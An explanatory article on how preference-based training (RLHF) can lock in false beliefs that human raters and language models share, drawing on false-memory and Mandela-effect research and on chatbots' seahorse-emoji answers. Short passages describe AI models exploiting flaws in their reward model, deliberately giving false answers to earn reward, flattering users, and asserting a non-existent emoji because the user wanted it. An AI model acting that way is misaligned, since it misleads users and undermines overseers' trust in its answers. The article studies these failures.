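# When human raters and AI models share the same false beliefs

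## How do human ratings train a model, and what is a shared error?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and the result of this first stage is called a base model. A base model can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant because it may follow a question with more questions, or with an answer in the style of an internet forum. Developers therefore train it further. One of the main methods is preference-based training, in which people called raters compare answers and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. Researchers usually call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

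Training on human ratings passes the raters' judgement on to the model, including their mistakes. Many of those mistakes do little harm because different raters make different ones. The problem is harder when the rater and the model hold the same false belief, so that the model gives a wrong answer and the rater thinks it is correct. A mistake that the model makes and its evaluator accepts is called a shared error.

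### From two answers to a trained model

Christiano and colleagues pioneered training on human ratings in 2017 with Atari-playing and robotic agents, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT gave the method the three-step form that later language models adopted. Developers first collect demonstrations of good answers and fine-tune the model on them. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly an answer would be rated. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model.

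For each comparison, the model writes two answers to the same prompt. The answers usually differ because the model draws its words at random from a probability distribution. A rater reads both and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that allows ties and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that forces a choice. Training usually ignores the grades and uses only the rater's choice of the better answer.

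Raters cannot read every answer that the model will write during training, so the reward model stands in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If seven raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about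 0.85.

Adding 100 to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged, because only the difference between the rewards matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, concludes more generally that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. No point on the reward scale therefore means "true". Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong. A reward model can learn from such a pair as readily as from any other.

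In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the objective in its standard form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is a prompt, π is the model in training, y is an answer that π writes, and E is the average over prompts and answers. Training maximizes the whole expression. The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from π_base, the model that training started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures that movement. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π_base, averaged over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

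The weight β, the KL coefficient, sets the balance between the two aims. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small β lets it move further to increase reward. The penalty is useful because a learned reward model is only an approximation, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that a model under optimisation can find and exploit its flaws. The starting point is usually the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, although the formula labels it "base". Some authors also define β inversely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the weight of the penalty as 1/β, so a larger β means stronger optimisation.

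Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N selection, the base model generates N answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Increasing N has roughly the same effect as decreasing β.

### The monocle pair

Suppose the prompt asks what the mascot of the board game Monopoly wears. One answer lists a top hat, a morning suit, a bow tie and a monocle, and the other leaves out the monocle. The second answer is correct because the mascot of the standard game has never worn a monocle, as the University of Chicago noted when it announced its psychologists' work on the subject. But many people remember one. Transparent Replications' *Report #8* describes an experiment in which participants picked a picture with a monocle more often than the correct picture.

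The rater in this example also remembers the monocle, so the correct answer seems to leave out the best-known detail, and the rater picks the monocle answer. That answer is marked "chosen" in the training data, and the Bradley-Terry fit raises its reward relative to the other answer's. The last step of training then teaches the model to favour the monocle answer, even though every part of the procedure worked as designed and no one was careless.

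People usually justify relying on comparisons by saying that judging is easier than writing, which Lambert gives as a core intuition behind the method. This is convincing for a poem or a clear explanation, since most people can recognise a good poem that they could not have written. But judging an answer to the mascot question from memory takes the same knowledge as writing one, so a rater who would have written "monocle" will approve of "monocle".

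Raters can also rate the same pair wrongly for other reasons, which call for different remedies. A rater who knows there is no monocle may make a random slip, such as misreading the answers or clicking the wrong button. If each of nine raters independently slips one time in ten, the majority will be wrong on fewer than one in a thousand pairs, so buying more ratings works well against this kind of error.

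A rater may also have a personal leaning. One who prefers short answers will choose the shorter answer here and in most other pairs, and will be right about the mascot by accident. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings measure real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Comparing raters can expose such a leaning, but asking the same rater twice does not, because the rater answers consistently. In a varied pool, some leanings offset others.

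A false memory differs from a slip or a personal quirk because many raters can share it. If most of the pool remembers the Monopoly man with a monocle, adding more raters only makes the same wrong verdict look more certain. If the base model has also absorbed the belief from what people write, it will produce monocle answers for the raters to approve. This kind of error occurs only when the model produces the false answer and the rater believes it. If the rater had kept a Monopoly box on the desk, the monocle answer would have lost, and training would have pushed against the model's mistake.

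Random noise and shared error are harder to separate in real ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues studied raters who gave inconsistent answers, which one would expect to be harmless noise. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing these raters would not have had those effects if their errors had cancelled out. People can more reasonably disagree about harm than about a cartoon character's clothing, and the size of the effect may not carry over to questions of fact. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that averaging safely removes whatever looks random in a set of ratings.

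### Flattery and deception

Shared errors are easy to confuse with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false stance that the prompt conveys, whether the user states it or implies it by how they frame the question. They exclude "competency failures", which are mistakes a model makes even when the prompt signals no stance. The monocle pair falls in this excluded category because the question about the mascot's clothes gives no hint of what the user believes.

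Changing the prompt shows whether a model is following the user or has the false belief itself. Suppose a user writes "I love his monocle, what else does he wear?" and the model's answer includes the monocle. If the monocle disappears from the answer when the remark is removed, the model was following the user. If it remains, the model has the error itself. The reverse test is for a user to say, correctly, that the mascot has no monocle. A flattering model will agree, while a model with the false belief has some reason to object.

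Flattery and shared errors also call for different remedies. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Having someone else rate them makes sense as a remedy for flattery, since that person has no stake in the opinion expressed in the prompt. But it does little to correct the false memory of the monocle, because the second person probably shares it.

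The two problems still both stem from how rewards are produced. Shapira and colleagues argue that when a program checks answers against the facts, a reward that favours wrong answers is best seen as a fault in the specification, which someone can find and repair. A reward learned from preferences, however, is supposed to reflect what raters favour, so if it favours agreeable answers, it accurately reflects the raters' own bias towards them. The same reasoning applies to the monocle, since the reward model that scores it highly has correctly predicted what its raters prefer.

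Deliberate deception differs more from a shared error. A deceptive model would in some sense have the correct information but give the false answer anyway, for instance because it earns more reward. In a shared error, the model writes what it has learned, so even a perfect lie detector would find no deception. Training can make the two harder to tell apart. A model that started with the right fact about the mascot, then learned from its rewards that monocles score well, might keep the fact and still write that the mascot has a monocle. The model would no longer be making an honest mistake, though the rater's role would be unchanged.

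### Where human ratings still enter

How much this matters depends on how much today's training still relies on human judgement. Mathematics and programming rely on it less than they did, because developers have largely moved to verifiable rewards. A program computes these by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code, which don't depend on a rater's memory. *G3PO* (2026), which proposes a training method that mixes both kinds of reward, credits this switch with large performance gains on tasks with definite outcomes.

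Most of what people ask a chatbot has no automatic test. *What Broke & Why* advises making tasks checkable wherever possible but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still describes learning from human feedback as the standard recipe, with verifiable rewards as the exception for domains that have ground-truth answers. Someone could write an answer key for the mascot question, and a program could then reject any answer containing a monocle, provided the key's author had looked at the game instead of trusting memory. But nobody writes such keys for every small fact mentioned in passing in a long answer.

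A model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater, is now a third source of reward alongside programs and people. How much it depends on people varies a good deal between projects.

- In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to respect privacy, people label leaks of private information and state which of two responses they prefer. A model judge learns to reproduce those labels and then supplies the reward, so the human judgements reach the agent at one remove.
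- *Crossing the Reward Bridge* gives the judge a reference answer and asks only whether a new answer matches it. Strong models agree closely with human evaluators on that narrower task, which removes the need for people to annotate each answer. The correctness of the reference then carries the weight.
- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) builds its reward from written criteria, code checks and an overall score. Three ordinary users compare some of the results afterwards, as a sanity check.

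The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its training practice more clearly than most developers of leading models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that judged its own answers to open-ended questions. Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's score on a benchmark of how well models judge answers from 87.0 to 89.6. For the successor model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it dropped the conventional reward model and has the language model grade answers against written rubrics, using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

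This arrangement greatly reduces the number of human raters whose memories can affect the outcome, but the writer and the judge can still share an error because they are the same network. If that network associates the mascot with a monocle, it will tend to do so in both roles, unless the rubric or the extra reasoning it does as a judge brings that detail into question.

We can't tell from one company's report what the others do. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. But companies still pay for human judgements. Lambert describes professional workforces producing the data for the most popular models, under contracts in which about $500,000 counts as small. People's preferences are also used to rank models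 after training. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert reports that Arena, a company that grew out of a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses.

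## Why do people misremember in the same way?

Many people misremember the Monopoly mascot as wearing a monocle. Fading memory alone wouldn't explain this, because people would forget different parts of his outfit and make different mistakes. Psychologists usually explain such errors by treating memory as reconstruction. People store part of what they see or hear and later fill the gaps from a schema, which is their general knowledge of what similar things are usually like. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemes*, define schemas as higher-order cognitive structures that help to explain how old knowledge combines with new information. Someone who remembers a rich old man in a top hat, but not his eyes, can add a monocle based on other characters of that kind.

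Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an expectation with evidence, shows how this could produce one error in many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general knowledge makes a monocle four times as likely as no monocle on a cartoon tycoon, and that a person has a faint memory of the mascot's face that is twice as likely to arise if he has no monocle as if he has one. The rule multiplies the two ratios, giving 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the monocle is still the better guess by two to one. A sharper memory, ten times as likely to arise if he has no monocle, gives 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, and the person answers correctly. Memories of the face vary, but people who grew up with the same cartoons have much the same expectation, so everyone whose memory is too weak to outweigh that expectation makes the same mistake.

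### A folk tale, an office and a list of words

The idea of memory as reconstruction goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In experiments described in *Remembering* (1932), he had people read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it several times at increasing intervals. In the tale, a young man joins a war party whose members turn out to be ghosts, and he dies the next morning. People found such stories hard to reproduce. According to LibreTexts' *Autobiographical Memories*, Bartlett's explanation was that the stories did not fit their expectations of how a story should go.

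DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces a retelling from the book that one reader gave after 20 hours. The canoes have become a boat. In the original, one young man refuses to join the party because he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he is, but in the retelling he refuses "on the ground of family ties". The ghosts are now the enemy instead of the hero's companions, which makes the battle more conventional.

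Bartlett's evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) points out that Bartlett published sample retellings but no totals, and that later researchers had failed to reproduce the result. With short delays, people's recall of the story improved over repeated tests. Bergman and Roediger replicated the result in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* by following the original procedure closely, with tests after 15 minutes and one week and a follow-up at six months. Their participants forgot much of the story and rationalised and distorted what remained. Bartlett never claimed that all remembering is unreliable, and he also reported some impressively accurate recall.

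Distortions can also build up as people pass material on. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared one person recalling the same material repeatedly with a chain of people, each of whom learned it from the person before. People in the chain forgot more of the material overall and distorted more of what they remembered. A detail that one person gets wrong becomes part of what the next person learns, which is one way many people can come to share the same error.

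William Brewer and James Treyens tested schemas in a real room in 1981. They left participants briefly in a graduate student's office and then asked what was in it. The office contained a typewriter, which people expected, and a skull, which they did not. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, report that 90% of the participants recalled the typewriter, 50% recalled the skull, and 30% recalled books, although there were none. Brewer and Treyens cautioned that participants could have inferred the typewriter from the kind of room without remembering it.

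Steyvers and Hemmer object that the experiment makes memory look worse than it is. The experimenters had removed objects that offices nearly always have, so sensible guesses became errors. Steyvers and Hemmer ran their own test with unaltered photographs of kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and streets. One group said what they would expect in each kind of scene without seeing a picture, and another studied pictures for two or ten seconds and recalled the objects. When people recalled an object that the first group strongly expected, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 18% for objects that few expected. Expectations were often right even without memory. If the first group's lists had been scored as answers, the first object listed would have been correct 85% of the time.

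One of the dining rooms had no tablecloth, but 19% of participants recalled one there. Relying on a schema therefore causes few errors overall, but those errors are concentrated in unusual cases. A rater who goes by what is usual will be right about most answers, and so will have little reason to stop.

The third classic experiment uses lists of words. James Deese invented the method in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived it, so psychologists call it the Deese-Roediger-McDermott or DRM procedure. Participants hear words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", which all relate to a word missing from the list, in this case "sleep". They write down the words they remember. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words, with instructions not to guess. They wrote down the missing word after 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled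 words from the middle of a list. In a second experiment, with 30 students and lists of 15 words, the rate rose to 55%.

In the first experiment, the students wrote down any other word that was not on the list after only 14% of the lists, so they were not guessing wildly. When they later saw a mixture of words, they said they had heard 84% of the missing words, 86% of the words on the lists and 2% of unrelated words. Trying to recall the words also made this error more common. In the second experiment, students later said they had heard the missing word for 81% of the lists they had tried to recall, compared with 72% of the lists after which they had done arithmetic.

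These errors may not need a schema in Bartlett's sense. Roediger and McDermott suggest that each word on the list may bring "sleep" to mind, whether or not the listener notices, and that the listener may later mistake the thought for something heard. Deese had found that the rate of false recall for a list correlated at 0.87 with how often its words made other people think of the missing one. A list built around "butterfly" produced no false recall, because its words rarely brought "butterfly" to mind. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott likewise found that 36 lists designed to produce the error differed widely in how often they did so. The participants shared a set of associations between words, and an experimenter who chooses a list with the right associations can predict which word people will wrongly remember.

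### The visual Mandela effect

Psychologists designed the office and word-list experiments to produce false memories, but people also misremember popular images outside such experiments. A false memory that many people share is called a Mandela effect, after a number of people who remembered Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, though he died in 2013. When the memory is of an image, it is called a visual Mandela effect. *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories* (Prasad and Bainbridge, 2022) was the first scientific study of this effect.

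They collected 40 images of popular characters and logos, some of them from online discussions of misremembered images. For each image, 100 participants saw the correct version and two altered versions, and chose the one they thought was correct. For instance, one altered Monopoly Man wore a monocle and the other wore glasses. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their choice and how familiar they were with the image, and estimated how often they had seen it.

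Prasad and Bainbridge set five conditions for a visual Mandela effect: few people identify the correct image, people falsely recognise one specific wrong version, they do so consistently, they make the error even when the image is familiar to them, and they are confident about it. Seven of the 40 images met the conditions: the Monopoly man, Curious George, Pikachu, C-3PO, Waldo, and the logos of Volkswagen and Fruit of the Loom. The two psychologists write in The Conversation's *New study seeks to explain the Mandela Effect* that people chose the correct version of these images about a third of the time or less. The researchers had deliberately included images with a reputation for being misremembered, so seven in 40 is not an estimate of how often people misremember images in general.

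In 2024, Transparent Replications repeated the experiment with 389 participants. Its researchers found a shared false memory for all seven images and also for Tom, the cat from *Tom and Jerry*. They also found a mistake in the original statistics. The question for each image is whether the leading wrong version beat the correct one by more than chance would allow. If a people chose the wrong version and b chose the correct one, the right test compares the two counts with an even split:

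χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

The original analysis counted every participant twice, because it added the people who did not choose each version as if they were separate participants. For the Apple logo, 80 people chose the correct version, 17 chose the most common wrong version and 3 chose the other. The analysis also entered the 20 who had not chosen the correct version and the 83 who had not chosen the most common wrong one. After the correction, the p-value for Waldo in the original data rose from 0.010 to 0.052, narrowly missing significance. The result for Waldo was clear in the larger replication.

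With the formula, we can also calculate from the published results how many people chose each image. In the original experiment, 57 participants chose the Monopoly man with a monocle and 26 chose the correct version. In the replication, the figures were 210 and 168. More people still chose the monocle, but the margin was the narrowest of the eight images, and a p-value of 0.031 is only modest evidence that people misremember in the same way. The best-known example is therefore one of the less secure. The evidence from C-3PO is much stronger, since 274 people remembered him with two gold legs and 85 with one silver leg.

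Prasad and Bainbridge also measured how consistent people are by repeatedly splitting the participants into random halves. The images' order of difficulty was nearly the same in both halves, with an average correlation of 0.92. Transparent Replications argues that this adds nothing, because two large random halves of one group will nearly always look alike. In its simulated data, the correlation was only 0.44 even though people strongly shared certain errors. The better evidence is that so many people chose the same wrong picture when another wrong picture was available.

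Participants made the same errors when they had no pictures to choose from. Prasad and Bainbridge also asked 50 people to draw the images from memory, and half of them gave the Monopoly man a monocle, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Memory Distortions Paint a Picture of the Past That Never Was*. They had to supply the monocle themselves, whereas people choosing from pictures might have got the idea from one of the options.

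### Why confidence and familiarity fail as warnings

People can often tell when their memory is poor. Across all 40 images in the replication, average confidence in an image correlated with average accuracy at 0.58. Among individual answers, the correlation was only 0.33, so confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was correct. Familiarity with the character was a weaker guide, at 0.23, but it correlated with confidence at 0.74. This suggests that people base their confidence partly on how well they know the character, and someone can know Pikachu very well without remembering what his tail looks like.

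The misremembered images account for part of this weakness. Transparent Replications removed all eight of them, recalculated the correlation between confidence and accuracy, and compared the result with 10,000 random removals of eight images. Removing the misremembered images strengthened the correlation more than almost any random removal did, and the same was true of familiarity. Low confidence is therefore a better sign of error on ordinary images than on these, though the test does not show that confidence is uninformative about these images. A developer who discarded every rating that a rater felt unsure about would remove many ordinary mistakes but keep many shared false memories, such as the monocle.

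Seeing the correct picture recently does little to prevent the error. Prasad and Bainbridge had 60 people examine the correct images on a screen, with each image blurred except for a small area around the mouse pointer so that the researchers could see which parts people inspected. Minutes later, participants chose between the image they had just seen and the popular wrong version, and they still tended to choose the wrong one. Those who chose wrongly had inspected the images in the same way as those who chose correctly, so they had not simply failed to look at the tail or the leg.

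Felton (2022), in *Study Finds The Mandela Effect Is Real, And Incredibly Difficult To Explain*, quotes the paper's finding that people attributed 67% of their errors on images with a shared false memory to remembering the false detail. On comparable images without one, the figure was 45%, and more of the errors were guesses. Some participants said they had seen the cornucopia, a horn-shaped basket, in a Fruit of the Loom logo that had none. Similarly, when Roediger and McDermott's students accepted a word that was missing from a list they had earlier tried to recall, they said 72% of the time that they remembered hearing it, rather than just knowing it was there. The figure was the same for words they had actually heard.

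People cannot easily detect a false memory from the way someone describes it. *Do False Memories Look Real?* cites an experiment in which observers watched videos of people recounting true and false emotional memories. The observers correctly identified 60% of the false memories and 53% of the true ones, when guessing would have given 50%. Those memories were of personal events, so the result may not apply to memories of a logo. But if a supervisor asks a rater who misremembers a logo "are you sure you remember it?", the rater will probably say yes and believe it.

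### Is the false version simply the more typical one?

If schemas cause these shared errors, the false version should be more typical of its kind than the real one. Several of the images fit this pattern. People remember Curious George with a tail, which monkeys usually have, and the Monopoly Man with a monocle, which rich men in old cartoons often wear. Prasad and Bainbridge suggest that people give C-3PO two gold legs because bodies are usually one colour and because films and pictures mostly show him from the waist up, so people fill in the legs themselves.

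Schemas explain the false memory of the Fruit of the Loom logo less well. Participants could choose the correct logo, a version with a cornucopia behind the fruit, or a version with a plate beneath it. People see fruit on plates far more often than in cornucopias, so a schema for fruit should have favoured the plate, but participants chose the cornucopia. Prasad told the University of Chicago that this counts against schemas being the whole explanation.

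A defender of schemas could reply that the relevant kind is a decorative heap of fruit, not fruit in general. In paintings, harvest decorations and old-fashioned emblems, such a heap may well suggest a cornucopia more strongly than it suggests a plate. This reply is reasonable, but if researchers can choose the kind after seeing the error, they can make almost any error look typical. A fair test would measure the expectation separately, as Steyvers and Hemmer did when they asked people what belongs in a kitchen before scoring anyone's memory of one. Researchers could show the heap of fruit to people who have never seen the logo and ask what should go with it.

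Another explanation is that people have seen the wrong version and remember it accurately. Prasad and Bainbridge checked this by collecting 100 pictures of each of the seven images from Google. The table shows the results, as reported by the Association for Psychological Science, alongside how many people chose the false and the correct version in the replication. The description of the false Volkswagen logo comes from Skepchick's *Did Curious George have a Tail?* (2022).

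| Image | False detail | People choosing the false and the correct version | Online pictures with the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-3PO | two gold legs | 274 and 85 | 24% |
| Curious George | a tail | 274 and 110 | none |
| Volkswagen logo | no gap between the letters | 251 and 111 | 18% |
| Pikachu | a black tip on the tail | 207 and 97 | under 5% |
| Waldo | no cane | 224 and 127 | 28% |
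| Fruit of the Loom logo | a cornucopia | 215 and 154 | none |
| Monopoly man | a monocle | 210 and 168 | none |

Exposure to wrong versions is a plausible cause of the errors about C-3PO, Waldo and the Volkswagen logo, because those versions circulate widely. Another 51% of the C-3PO pictures did not show his legs, so only about a quarter could have corrected the error. But exposure does not explain the false memory that Curious George has a tail, the second-strongest case in the table, because the search found no pictures of him with one. It also does not easily explain why people chose a false version minutes after studying the correct one.

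But even if the search had returned a random sample, which search engines don't do, finding no false pictures among 100 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. What Google showed around 2022 may also differ from what people saw as children. And people can learn a false detail without seeing it in a picture of the character, for example from a joke, a costume or a similar figure. A reader commenting on the Association for Psychological Science's article suggested Mr. Peanut, a peanut brand's mascot who wears a top hat and a monocle, as one such figure.

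Prasad and Bainbridge also reported that participants had seen the misremembered images about as often as the others, which would suggest that unfamiliarity was not the cause. Transparent Replications could not reproduce this result from the original data. It ran the comparison in seven ways, and five showed a significant difference in how often people had seen the two groups of images. The role of exposure is therefore less settled than the original paper implied.

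Some shared distortions may occur without a schema or a false picture. The Association for Psychological Science describes six experiments in which Zekun Sun, Subin Han and Chaz Firestone asked 700 people to reproduce unfamiliar shapes from memory. Participants consistently made the shapes spikier than they were. When each person copied the last person's version, the shapes grew more jagged and gained new parts. No one had a schema for these shapes, so the bias must have come from how people store or recall shapes in general. In the University of Chicago's *False Memories, explained*, Bainbridge similarly suggests that some images have inherent qualities that lead people to misremember them.

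Prasad and Bainbridge conclude that different images produce false memories for different reasons, and the evidence supports this. Typicality explains many shared errors but doesn't reliably predict them. Someone who checked a model's answers only where the truth is unusual would check whether Curious George has a tail, but might never think to check whether a clothing logo has a cornucopia.

### Repeated statements and overlooked errors

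Raters mostly read statements, and they can accept a false one without any memory of what it describes. Repetition alone can make a statement more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people rate how true a list of trivia statements seems, then later rate a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. On average, they rate the old statements as truer, even when those statements are false. The effect can occur even when a statement contradicts something the person knows.

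The main explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Clear print or simple wording can produce the same feeling without repetition, which may be one reason raters favour fluent answers. Relying on this feeling is reasonable because there are many ways to get a fact wrong and usually only one way to get it right, so the version people hear most often tends to be true. It misleads them when one false version becomes popular, as with the monocle.

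People can also recognise something correctly but be wrong about why they recognise it. *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility to false fame* describes a railway ticket agent who was robbed and later picked a sailor out of a police line-up. The sailor was innocent, but he looked familiar because the agent had sold him tickets. The same paper describes the false fame effect, in which people read out the names of unknown people, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and later mistake some of them for famous names. They remember having seen the name but not where. Similarly, a rater who has often seen the claim about the monocle may forget that it came from jokes and internet arguments, and feel only that it is well known.

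The Moses illusion is different because people have the correct knowledge but don't use it. When experimenters ask, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know Noah built the ark. They make this mistake even after a warning that some questions contain errors. People accept the wrong name because Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water, but they notice the error at once if the question names Richard Nixon.

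People overlook errors in logos in much the same way. *Misspelled logotypes* describes a virtual reality experiment in which participants came across brand names without trying to learn them. Afterwards, they recognised the misspelled names less well than the correct ones. The researchers conclude that participants had mistaken the misspelled names for the genuine ones, much as a reader may see CHOLOCATE and read "chocolate". When participants had longer to look, they recognised the misspelled names almost as well as the correct ones. Expectations can even affect what people report while they are looking. When Steyvers and Hemmer showed people a photograph of Brewer and Treyens's office and asked them to list its contents, three people listed a book.

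Raters can correct an error they overlooked more easily than a false memory. Suppose a long answer about the history of Monopoly mentions the mascot's monocle in passing. A rater who knows that he has none may miss the detail while following the rest of the answer, but would probably catch it with more time or if asked directly, "Does he wear a monocle?" A rater who falsely remembers the monocle will confidently answer yes.

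## Do language models make the same mistakes as people?

A rater who wrongly remembers the Monopoly man as having a monocle will approve of an answer that mentions one, but training can reward that mistake only if the model sometimes makes it. A language model did not grow up with the game or with cartoons of rich old men, so it cannot have picked up the belief exactly as people do. It may instead copy a false statement that people have written, or infer from a pattern that something should exist, much as a person uses a schema to fill a gap in memory.

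One wrong answer rarely shows whether a model copied a falsehood or inferred it, but the two kinds of error need different corrections. Copied falsehoods should fade as corrections become more common in the training text. An inferred falsehood can appear even if nobody has ever written it. For example, if a developer deleted every sentence about the Monopoly mascot's monocle, a model that had read about enough other cartoon tycoons might still say he wears one.

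### Copied misconceptions

The best-known test of whether language models copy people's false beliefs is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health and law, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text would repeat a falsehood if people wrote it often enough. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they do better than smaller ones on most other tests. This fits the idea of copying, because a model that is better at predicting human writing is also better at predicting the misconceptions in it.

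A high score on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating people's mistakes. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. Developers can also teach a model the truth about a few hundred famous misconceptions without changing how it handles obscure ones.

### The seahorse emoji

Many people remember a seahorse emoji, but no phone keyboard has ever had one, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026). It is missing from the early Japanese sets of 1997 and 1999 and from Unicode, the standard that lets devices exchange text and emoji. The Unicode Consortium declined a seahorse in 2018, and nobody has made a serious proposal for one since. The consortium's *Emoji Recently Added, v18.0* explains that new emoji come from proposals it receives, so it has had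 no seahorse to approve. Broni (2026), in *What's New In Unicode 18.0*, lists a pickle, a meteor and a lighthouse among the emoji the consortium approved on 16 September 2026.

A 1988 Toshiba word processor included a picture of a seahorse, which the researcher Matt Sephton found in its manual among pictures of the zodiac animals. The seahorse took the dragon's place, probably because the Japanese word for seahorse means "the dragon's lost child". Emojipedia doubts that this explains why people remember a seahorse emoji, since few of them can have used that machine.

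In 2025, users noticed that some chatbots also answered that a seahorse emoji exists. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* describes GPT-5 confirming that it existed, then printing a unicorn, a dragon and many other animals, with a correction after each one. Claude Sonnet 4 printed a unicorn, a wave and an apology, but still answered that "there is definitely a seahorse emoji". Google's AI Mode answered correctly and described the emoji as a collective false memory. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI also answered correctly.

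duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes two explanations from the researcher Theia Vogel for the belief in a seahorse emoji. Models may believe in it because so many people in their training data do. Or people and models may have inferred it separately, because Unicode has emoji for so many other sea animals that a seahorse seems bound to have one. Both explanations could be true, and the chatbots' answers don't distinguish them. A better test would be to ask models about a sea animal that has no emoji and whose emoji nobody claims to remember. If models said that one existed too, they would be inferring it rather than copying people.

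Researchers have also proposed a mechanism for the strange behaviour that follows the first "yes". A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the vector h, and compares it with a vector u for each token, or piece of text, that it can print. The closer the match, the higher the token's probability:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h)

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang, who applies this to the emoji. To print "hello", the model must build a vector close to the one for "hello". To print a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The same method works for a fish, because "fish" plus "emoji" is close to the vector for a real fish emoji. No seahorse emoji exists, but the probabilities must still add up to one, so the nearest available tokens become the most likely and the model prints a horse or a sea creature. Each wrong emoji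 then becomes part of the input for the next token, so the model can correct itself and try again.

This explains the failed attempts better than it explains the belief. A model could build the same combination for any emoji a user asked it to print, whether or not it had first said that the emoji existed. Claude Sonnet 4 also kept saying that the emoji existed after failing to produce it. The false belief and the missing token are separate problems, and only the belief could be an error that people share. A rater who remembers a seahorse emoji could approve of the answer "yes" but would be unlikely to approve of a unicorn emoji printed in its place.

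Tangermann blames the chatbots' eagerness to please. That may contribute to the error when a user asks to see the emoji, since the request assumes that there is one. But the question "Is there a seahorse emoji?" signals no opinion, so answering "yes" is not sycophancy under the definition Shapira and colleagues use.

Models released after GPT-5 have answered better but are still unreliable. In *AI Roundtable Debate*, the AI company Opper had six models choose between presenting the seahorse emoji and a reply that denied its own premise. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonar Pro correctly noted that Unicode has no such emoji, while Kimi K2.5 presented a squid as the seahorse. All six, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still voted to present the emoji, on the grounds that the user wanted it.

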